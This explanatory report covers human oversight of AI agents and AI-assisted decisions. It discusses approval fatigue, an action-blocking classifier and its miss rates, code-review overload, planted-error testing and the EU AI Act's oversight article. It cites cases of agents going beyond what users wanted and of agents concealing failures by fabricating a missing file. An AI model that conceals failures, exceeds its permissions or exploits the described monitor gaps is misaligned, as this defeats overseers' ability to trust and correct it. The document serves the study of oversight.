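Waymo's main remedy after the blackout was to remove a human check that its remote staff could not keep up with. Software companies face a similar choice with AI coding agents, which carry out a programming task in many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands, with little human direction. People usually check an agent's work at two points. During the task, the agent may ask permission to run a command, and afterwards a developer may review the code before it becomes part of the product. Permission prompts are quick to answer but very frequent. A review takes longer and requires the reviewer to understand code they did not write.

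### Permission prompts

In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of these prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. The company calls this approval fatigue.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of all prompts. To measure attention, researchers need prompts whose right answers they already know.

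#### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested its "auto mode" classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions, on the same commands.

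| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent. If either had been able to block a command, the human check would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 commands, or 89.6 percent.

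People blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only part of the result, because people approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

Anthropic estimates that developers are prompted to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A hundred in an eight-hour day is 12 or 13 an hour, which is about the maximum manageable rate for a control-room operator under alarm standards.

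#### Limits of the test

Anthropic studied its own product and used the results to justify changing it. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans run in auto mode unless a user or administrator has chosen another default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a wrong approval could not destroy anything of theirs. Developers with their own work at risk might check more carefully, but they might also be in more of a hurry. Anthropic does not state whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it did not, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

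The classifier's 89 percent may be too favourable as well, because the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that the classifier missed 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. An attentive user should rarely make this mistake, because users know what they meant. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

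#### Records of real use

In the August data, users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people think about plans but approve commands without much thought. The gap may also arise because users often want to change even a reasonable plan, while nearly all commands are harmless. In that case, even fully attentive users would reject far more plans than commands.

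Many users have stopped answering approval prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules are very broad. For these users, an automatic check mostly covers commands that would otherwise run unchecked.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These rates leave out unflagged sessions, so they do not show which mode causes less harm overall. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 harmful flagged sessions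 per 100,000 under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Users may also choose different modes for different kinds of work.

### Reviewing finished code

Developers normally submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can read before they join the shared code. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests. Even if the mode is only partly responsible for the increase, faster command approval sends more work to code reviewers.

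He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In a more cautious estimate that removes changes affecting everyone in the same month, the researchers attribute a 46 percent increase to AI use.

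The company also had more active developers by then, so total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people acting as reviewers grew only 1.5 times, and each had about twice as many pull requests to deal with. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, these rounded figures imply:

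| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but output grew so much faster that the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a count of pull requests understates the extra work. AI reviewers covered part of the gap, and their share of pull requests rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

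Careful human review also became slower for the changes that still went through it. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received comments took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of review. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by having more changes bypass this review.

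Code quality showed no sharp decline. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human reviewers may have been catching few serious defects before, or AI reviewers may have caught them instead. Defects may also take longer to appear, and counting undone changes misses security holes and code that is hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use, so other firms may see a smaller increase in output and less strain on reviewers.

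Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The review rate for pull requests with such a trace was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed as fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

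### How developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. The developers set limits in advance, worked out a plan with the agent, sometimes watched it run, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched much, but put their effort into the plan and broke work into small pieces they could test separately, partly to make the review easier.

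Review was still hard because there was a lot of code, and developers found unfamiliar code slow to read. When they asked an agent to fix one problem, it might change other parts of the code too, so they felt they had to review everything again. If each review takes 30 minutes and the agent needs three rounds of corrections, the developer spends two hours reviewing. Some developers read every line of code that would join a larger system but let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Many took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct or assuming that an agent had followed its plan.

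Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. The interviews show how enthusiasts with ample resources worked in mid-2025, and agents have become much more capable since. Longer tasks would probably make watching an agent work even less practical.

### Defects that pass the tests

The controlled study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong with these shortcuts. Its 36 participants each worked on six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the tests provided. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

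Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had done some checking:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| All silent defects | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
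| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect in other ways. In one task, the code failed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. In five cases across the study, participants produced evidence like this and still didn't see what it meant.

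Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of the extra time may have gone on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The tasks were short and artificial, and success ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the defect, so the overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary code review. The study does show that a record of someone running tests and asking questions is weak evidence of effective review.

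### Matching output to review hours

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the limit on human review as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the total reviewer time available. Naito had in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and no mechanical test can establish that it is correct. Code differs in both respects, because a company controls its own agents and can test much of what they write. The inequality still applies to whatever a person has to judge, such as the silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

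Suppose 20 reviewers have 5 hours a week each, or 100 hours in total, and receive 160 pull requests that need 30 minutes each, or 80 hours of work. With the growth seen at the company that He and colleagues studied, 30 reviewers would have 150 hours for 496 pull requests that need 248 hours. They could review 60 percent of the pull requests properly or spend 18 minutes on every one. If review time also rose in proportion to the median pull request size, each would need 52 minutes, and the reviewers could properly cover only 35 percent.

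Reviews can be slow even when the inequality holds. As in any queue, waits become long well before the reviewers are fully busy, so a team that wants prompt reviews has to keep some reviewer time free.

Adding reviewers helps for a while, but Naito shows that a one-off increase in capacity only postpones the overload when the workload grows at a compound rate. Output at He and colleagues' company tripled in about 14 months. If it kept growing at that rate, doubling the reviewers' hours would postpone the overload by eight or nine months. Growth may well slow, but a company that plans to solve the problem by hiring should work out how long each round of new reviewers will be enough.

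### Slowing or pausing agents

A company could instead limit what its agents submit, much as air traffic managers hold flights at the gate. The team with 150 hours can review 300 pull requests a week at 30 minutes each. If it keeps a tenth of its time in reserve, it can accept 270. Agents and developers could produce 496, so the limit would cut output by 46 percent. Managers may consider this too great a loss, particularly if most of the lost changes would have been harmless.

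The limit has to take effect before the queue is full. Suppose the team can review 60 pull requests a day and promises a review within two working days. The queue must then not exceed 120. If agents already at work will submit another 40, they should start no new tasks once the queue reaches 80. Software can enforce this threshold quickly because it doesn't have to judge the code's quality. That speed is useful when oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene", which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists among the failures it examines.

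A limit on the number of pull requests would encourage developers to submit fewer, larger ones. A limit on estimated review minutes would be harder to get around this way, but someone has to make the estimates. Managers will also be tempted to raise either limit before a product launch, as airports are when airlines want more flights.

### Reviewing by risk

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review. Suppose the team sorts its 496 as follows:

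| Risk | Share | Pull requests | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 74 | 60 | 74 |
| Medium | 30% | 149 | 20 | 50 |
| Low | 55% | 273 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 124 hours, or 83 percent of the 150 available. The difficulty is sorting the pull requests correctly. Suppose 20 of the 496 contain a serious defect, and that reviewers find 60 percent of these defects when they spend an hour on each pull request but only 30 percent when they spend about 20 minutes. If they spend 18 minutes on every pull request, they find 6 of the 20 defects. If the sorting puts 15 of the defective pull requests in the high-risk group and 3 in the medium-risk group, they find about 10. But if the sorting is no better than chance, they find fewer than 4, because 11 of the 20 defective pull requests receive no human review.

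What code does is a fairly reliable sign of its risk. Code that handles payments, passwords or data deletion deserves more attention than a change to a button's colour. The size of a change is a less reliable sign, because a one-line change can remove a security check. Anthropic similarly sorts an agent's actions by what they do. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check, since developers can inspect and undo the edits, but most other actions go to the classifier.

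### Planting errors to measure attention

A company could turn Anthropic's test into a routine measure by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and counting how often people stop it. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray pictures.

If one prompt in 50 were planted, a developer who answers 200 prompts a day would receive 4 planted ones a day, or 20 in a working week. If the developer stopped 10 of the 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. This is precise enough to distinguish a fairly attentive person from one who catches 5 percent, but not to rank colleagues. Code reviews are much less frequent, so a reviewer who does 10 a week, with a defect planted in one of every 20, would need 40 weeks to see 20 planted defects. A team of 20 such reviewers would see that many in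 two weeks, so the measure works better for teams.

Planted errors might also make people more careful, but the evidence is thin. In the silent-defect study, participants fixed 28 percent of the defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Practice could account for some of this improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the agent's code had visibly failed in the task just before, and in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

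The second group had only six people, so the difference may be partly luck. If the effect does fade after one good result, a company would have to plant an error in about every second task to sustain it, and reviewers would spend half their time on fake work. Planting errors is therefore more useful for detecting that a check has stopped working than for repairing it. The company also has to make sure that planted errors never reach customers.

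### Automatic checks, with people for plans and irreversible steps

Another proposal is to let software approve routine actions and have people review only plans and irreversible steps. Suppose a team's agents take 100,000 actions a week, 20 of them dangerous. If people reviewed every action and caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, they would stop about 3. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier caught 83 percent of real dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary ones. At those rates, it would stop about 17 of the 20 dangerous actions and wrongly block about 400 harmless ones.

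If a person reviewed only the actions the classifier blocked, about one prompt in 25 would be dangerous instead of one in 5,000. Anthropic's design usually returns a blocked action to the agent instead, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, when something is probably wrong.

The classifier would still miss about 3 dangerous actions a week. A separate rule could require a person to confirm every irreversible action, such as deleting a customer database, regardless of the classifier's output. If 200 of the 100,000 actions were irreversible and 20 developers shared them, each would see two a day, which is few enough to think about, provided the list of irreversible actions is complete. The person also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, since a veto without independent information protected nobody in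 the Patriot cases. A prompt could show the number of records a command would delete and the time of the last backup.

Research on failed agents gives some support for having people review agents' plans. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. The original error typically entered about 18 percent of the way through, long before the failure became visible. A person who questions the plan at the start could prevent some of these errors with little effort. But approving a plan does not show that the agent followed it, and treating approval as if it did is one of the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among developers.

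An independent automatic checker could do part of the remaining work. In 72 percent of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. A separate checker would therefore have had something to find in about 60 runs. An AI model did the classification for this study, so the percentages may be off, and the researchers did not test how many failures a checker would prevent.

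### Whether better prompts would restore judgement

Anthropic interprets its results as a reason to automate routine approval. A critic could answer that the prompts were badly designed, because users saw the same question for harmless and dangerous commands and got used to saying yes. The same users rejected 39 percent of plans, so they were willing to disagree with the agent when they had something worth judging. The test compared the classifier only with the existing prompts, not with less frequent or more informative ones.

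The case for automation is stronger for routine commands. Testers blocked only 17 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing users fewer prompts would probably not be enough. A new design would have to raise that rate more than fivefold to match the classifier. The artificial setting may explain some of the gap, but even a careful user would struggle to examine hundreds of commands a day and still get much work done.

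The argument for better design is more convincing where the decision depends on what the user wants, because the classifier typically erred by inferring consent that the user had not given. Rare, specific prompts could help in these cases. But Bainbridge's warning also applies, because a developer who no longer follows the agent's routine work may not understand an unusual step well enough to judge it.

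An experiment could help settle the disagreement. One group of developers would receive the existing prompts, and another would receive prompts only for irreversible actions, each with a plain description of what the action would destroy. Researchers would plant the same dangerous commands in both groups' work, preferably while the developers worked on copies of their own projects, and run the classifier on those commands for comparison.

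## Which lessons carry over to AI-mediated decisions

Engineers learned to deal with overloaded operators mostly in reactors, aircraft and refineries, where they understood fairly well how the machines worked. An AI model that advises a nurse, drives a taxi or writes code gets much of its behaviour from training data, and its developers often can't predict what it will do in a new situation. The people who supervise it have the same limits as other operators, so lessons about people should still apply, but lessons that depend on how the machine behaves are less certain to carry over.

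### The case for transfer

A person needs time to notice a problem, understand it, decide and act, whether a pump or an AI model caused it. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. Dobbe points out that the National Transportation Safety Board treated the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also faulted Uber for its "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency". Bainbridge had described the same problem 35 years earlier.

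Dobbe argues that to make an AI system safe, developers have to analyse the people who use it, the organisation around it and the people it affects, because changing the model alone is not enough. He cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of an automated risk classification. According to Dobbe, the process did not take into account the debts and lost homes that followed, and had no safeguard to stop it. A more accurate model would have led to fewer false accusations, but officials would still have had no good way to notice those that remained.

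Dobbe takes three principles from Leveson's work and applies them to operators who share control with AI. The operators should have more than one way to keep the system safe, enough time and feedback to act in small steps, and a chance to see reversible errors before they do serious harm. Suppose an agent has to change 10,000 customer records. If it changes 100, shows the result and waits, a mistake affects 1 percent of the records and the operator can undo it.

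Dobbe bases these lessons on past accidents and does not test them on AI. He thinks it would be naive to expect them to apply straightforwardly, because AI systems are so flexible that their behaviour is hard to model. A hazard analysis might still help an organisation see when it shouldn't use AI at all.

### STPA on three AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried Leveson's STPA on a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a machine-learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. They drew three control diagrams for each, ranging from data collection to everyday use, and found that the method's steps needed few changes.

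In the sepsis diagrams, a warning that doctors may ignore is one more piece of feedback for them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the software partly controls the doctors, and a false alarm becomes more dangerous. The analysis also covers the people who prepare the training data, who could include measurements that reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on these measurements might look accurate but raise the alarm too late to give anyone extra time.

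Rismani and colleagues had to widen the list of losses. For image generators, they listed losses of creativity, diversity and reputation, but no physical injuries. They also found that developers cannot directly control what a model learns, which makes it hard to draw a useful boundary around the model.

The study shows that analysts can carry out STPA on AI systems, but not that doing so prevents harm. The lead author did the analyses and checked them with experts, and the team did not compare the results with those of another method. None of the three systems was an AI agent. Rismani and colleagues expect their diagrams to help with agents too, because the diagrams show where people lack control, but this is still untested.

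### A 200-second warning

STPA identifies hazards but does not quantify their risks. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes multiplying the usual risk estimate by a score for how well the AI, the operators and the organisation work together. A score of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, a lower score reduces it, and the maximum of 2 doubles it.

Their example is a ship taking on liquid hydrogen as fuel. An AI model predicts whether leaking hydrogen will exceed its lower flammability limit in 200 seconds, and warns the control room. If the operators need 150 seconds to understand the warning and respond, they have 50 seconds to spare and can avoid an expensive emergency shutdown. If they are too slow, or the model misses the leak, the shutdown starts automatically when the gas reaches the limit. As long as the shutdown works, a mistake by the AI causes a financial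 loss but no deaths.

The score itself is less convincing. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 increases the estimated risk by half, and Flehmig and colleagues do not yet have a tested way to choose the figure for a given control room. The hydrogen system is also an easy case for transfer, since engineers can name the hazard in advance and physics determines how quickly the gas spreads.

### Hazards that nobody can list

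*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers show that a critical system such as an autopilot is safe. They describe its surroundings, state what it must do, list the hazards and derive safety requirements, and only then specify and check the system. Many AI models are general-purpose, and their developers can't do the early steps properly because one customer may use a model for legal advice and another for chemistry. The companies that build applications on the model have to do those steps.

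The model is also hard to check, because nobody understands in detail how it works and testing gives only weak evidence about rare failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. Running 10,000 copies nonstop would take more than 34 years to reach that total.

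Bloomfield and Rushby suggest studying a range of representative applications in detail and adding guards. A guard is a simpler, separately checked program that keeps a system within known safe limits. A reactor's protection system, for example, monitors a few pressures, temperatures and flows without modelling everything inside the core. A guard on an insulin pump could block any dose when blood sugar is low, whatever the learning program recommends. The guard could not make the program give more insulin when the patient needs it, so the pump would also need an alarm for high blood sugar.

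Hazardous states are also easier to list than the ways of reaching them. A coding agent could destroy a customer database through many different sequences of commands, but they all pass through a state in which the agent is about to delete live data that has no usable backup. Software can check for a backup before any deletion. Such checks work less well when the harm comes from the content of an answer, as with legal advice that overlooks a recent ruling, because checking the advice takes nearly as much expertise as writing it.

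### Deadlines without physics

Engineers can use a reactor's heat output and the amount of cooling water to calculate how long its crew has to act before damage occurs. An AI agent's command may take effect at once, and no physical process sets how long a person has to stop it. A critic could therefore argue that this method does not carry over to AI agents, because there is no available time to compare with the time a person needs.

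However, designers can often choose the time available. Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes to check a deletion and may be away from the desk for 20. If the company holds every deletion for 30 minutes, the reviewer has 5 minutes to spare. Ten deletions in sequence would then add five hours to a task, so the company would probably group them or hold only those it can't undo. The weakness of a chosen delay is that a manager can shorten it when a project is late, much as airports exceed their declared limits, whereas a reactor's manager can't make the fuel cool faster.

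### Identical copies and frequent replacements

Hospitals that use the same AI model share its mistakes, unlike nurses, who make different ones. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars all ran the same software and sent their requests at once. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend backing up an AI component with a differently built one, but warn that engineers cannot assume the two will fail independently. Companies can also install an update on a few copies first, which catches faults in the update but doesn't help when every copy mishandles an outside event, such as a blackout. One advantage of identical copies is that a single correction fixes all of them, whereas retraining a thousand nurses could take months.

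Operators also need time to learn how a system behaves, and a company may replace an AI model before its operators have learned this. If a company changes its coding model every 13 weeks, a reviewer who gets one planted defect every two weeks will see only six or seven per version, too few to tell whether the reviewer is good at catching that version's mistakes. The company can at least keep its displays, permissions and guards the same when the model changes, so that operators can still use what they know about them.

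The evidence for a system's safety goes out of date as well. Bloomfield and Rushby want more automation in updating assurance cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. This would speed up engineers' work but would not help operators learn faster.

### Errors that look like good work

An AI model can present a wrong answer in fluent prose or with a precise percentage. Older systems also gave misleading information that looked normal, such as the valve light at Three Mile Island and the missile symbol on the Patriot screen. But AI agents can add to the problem by describing their own work inaccurately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not find.

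#### The nurse experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and the resilience engineer David Woods tested how misleading AI predictions affect people who also have other information. They describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 real intensive care cases from the past and rated how concerned they were about each patient. A good judge would give high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

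The participants worked with no AI help, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both. Compared with working without AI, they did 53 to 67 percent better when the predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100 percent because the measure is how well people told the two groups apart. Suppose that without AI, people rate emergency patients 7 on average and the others 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60 percent gain widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 percent loss closes it, and a 120 percent loss means people are slightly more worried about the patients who are not in danger than about the emergency patients.

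Adding notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the notes did not support it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo as saying that the prediction, shown as a red bar, "swept everything else away". Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the participants could all see independent information, in this case the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, but they still followed the wrong prediction. A veto may therefore require more than good information. For example, people might have to record their own judgement before they see the machine's, though this takes extra time.

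#### Average gains and rare losses

A hospital could reasonably weigh a tool's gains against its losses, but Morey, Rayo and Woods object to averaging them because an average hides the worst cases. Suppose a tool were always at its best or its worst, with a gain of 60 percent or a loss of 108 percent. Nurses would do better on average as long as it was at its best more than about 64 percent of the time, and at 95 percent the average gain would be over 50 percent. Yet even at 95 percent, 50 of every 1,000 patients would have a nurse who could no longer tell whether they were in danger. A nurse without AI would have judged some of these patients correctly, since the model did badly on some cases that nurses found easy.

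The large number of participants makes the effect hard to dismiss as chance, but there were only 10 patients, so the extreme figures depend on a few cases. Most participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would perform. The experiment also tests reliance more than speed, because it varied the AI's help and accuracy but not the time allowed or the number of patients waiting. Nurses in a hurry might rely on the prediction even more, but that would need a separate test.

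### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents gradually damages the abilities that oversight requires. If they are right, organisations can't treat operator capacity as fixed, because a team that could supervise 20 agents in January might manage only 15 in December. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new data, so it helps to separate the findings they cite from their own inferences.

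#### What the research found

Older research on automation in general supports Bainbridge's ironies. Recent studies of AI found that users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Developers have also written that supervising coding agents is tedious and makes it hard to stay engaged.

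None of these findings comes from testing the same people's ability to oversee agents before and after months of doing it. The essay writers were producing text rather than checking someone else's. Personal accounts are a poor guide to performance. In a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster, according to AI Frontiers. The tools have changed since, but people can presumably still misjudge their own performance. Anthropic's approval test measured a decline in attention, but only within one session, and a night's rest might reverse it.

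#### What Mitchell and colleagues infer

The main inference for AI-mediated decisions is that overseers' skills decline over the long term, as Bainbridge thought operators' skills did in process plants. This is plausible, particularly for people who never learn to do the task without AI. It is not known how quickly the decline happens or how much regular practice would prevent it.

A second inference is that tired reviewers may affect what models learn. Developers use people's approval to judge and train models. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, the models may learn to produce more of it, which gives reviewers even less reason to check. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and do not document one in a deployed agent. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models, which they take as a reason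 not to rely on human feedback to correct problems. This trend would also weaken the loop, because tired people's approvals would count for less.

#### Objections and remedies

To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as part of a plan with many steps. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't get better at it. They have a stronger answer to those who expect clearer explanations to solve the problem. They accept that better tools would help, but warn that explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more. The nurse experiment supports part of this, since its notes did not protect people from a misleading prediction.

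The paper proposes many remedies, including breaks, job rotation, planted errors and regular work without AI. Most of these use up some of the capacity they are meant to protect. If a team with 150 reviewer hours a week spends a fifth of them on unaided work, it has 120 left, so at 30 minutes each it can review 240 changes instead of 300. The paper also acknowledges that managers who monitor reviewers for signs of fatigue could use the data to judge their performance.

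### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

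Neither article sets a maximum number of decisions per person or a minimum time for each, and neither requires a trial in which overseers must catch errors. A company could train a reviewer, provide a stop button and then send that person 400 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. A strict regulator could conclude that this isn't effective oversight, and providers must document their assessment of the oversight measures a system needs. But the Act doesn't explicitly require anything like the nuclear practice of timing a plant's own crews.

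Morey, Rayo and Woods criticise Article 14 for not examining how AI changes people's decisions, which is slightly unfair because the article mentions automation bias. But being aware of the bias may not be enough, since participants in their study could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. Discussing the draft law in 2022, Dobbe cited a warning that oversight rules could lead to rubber-stamping and leave frontline staff blamed for failures they could not prevent.

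The obligations have also been delayed. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review reported the change that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

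Even then, Article 14 will cover only some of the systems whose operators struggle to keep up. Under the Act as adopted, the article does not apply directly to cars, because they come mainly under separate vehicle legislation. An ordinary coding agent is not on the high-risk list, although the software it helps write may be.

### Treatments and their conditions

Each engineering treatment works only under certain conditions. The last three columns of the table are judgements based on the cases, not measurements:

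| Treatment | Condition it depends on | Clinical advice | Vehicle fleets | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Harm develops slowly, or designers can delay it | Sometimes, depending on the illness | Partly, because a stopped car can block a road | Yes for work on a copy, but live systems need an added delay |
| Fewer alarms | Staff can decide in advance which signals need a response | Partly | Yes for familiar requests | Partly, because one command can be safe or harmful |
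| Limits on incoming work | Someone can hold work back at a tolerable cost | No for emergencies | Yes before cars set out | Yes, because unfinished code can usually wait |
| Ecological display | Measurements obey stable relations | Partly, because patients vary | Partly, for positions and blocked roads | Rarely, because no physical law governs correct code |
| Shared reserves | Units need help at different times, and someone pays for slack | Partly | No in a citywide event | Partly, because reviews can wait but surges are common |
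| STPA | Analysts can list hazards and identify who controls what | Yes for a tool with one purpose | Mostly | Partly, because the agent's tasks are open-ended |
| Human veto | Operators have independent information and time, and use both | Not reliably | Not when requests arrive together | Rarely for frequent commands, more often for plans |
| Automatic limit | Software can measure the hazard, and stopping does little harm | Yes for doses, no for diagnoses | Yes for speed, but stopping can cause harm | Yes for spending and deletion, no for code quality |

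Some entries depend on how an organisation uses the AI. For example, a hospital can't hold back patients who need urgent care, but it can limit the number of alerts its software sends about them. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes limiting alerts on submarines, where one technician who also helps operate the combat system would review AI warnings about a network of nearly 1,000 nodes.

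The proposed software would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as a high load. The AI would then handle more of the minor warnings itself and show the technician only the most serious. If the submarine was communicating with the outside, which gives an attacker a way in, the software would lower the threshold for showing a warning.

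This resembles a limit on aircraft in an air traffic sector, except that the limit changes with the operator's other work. The danger is that the AI would decide what to hide when the technician was least able to check. Conklin and colleagues would keep every hidden warning for later audit and regularly make the technician review some warnings that the AI could have handled alone. They say they have not yet tested their central hypothesis, that the submarine's surroundings predict how well people review warnings.
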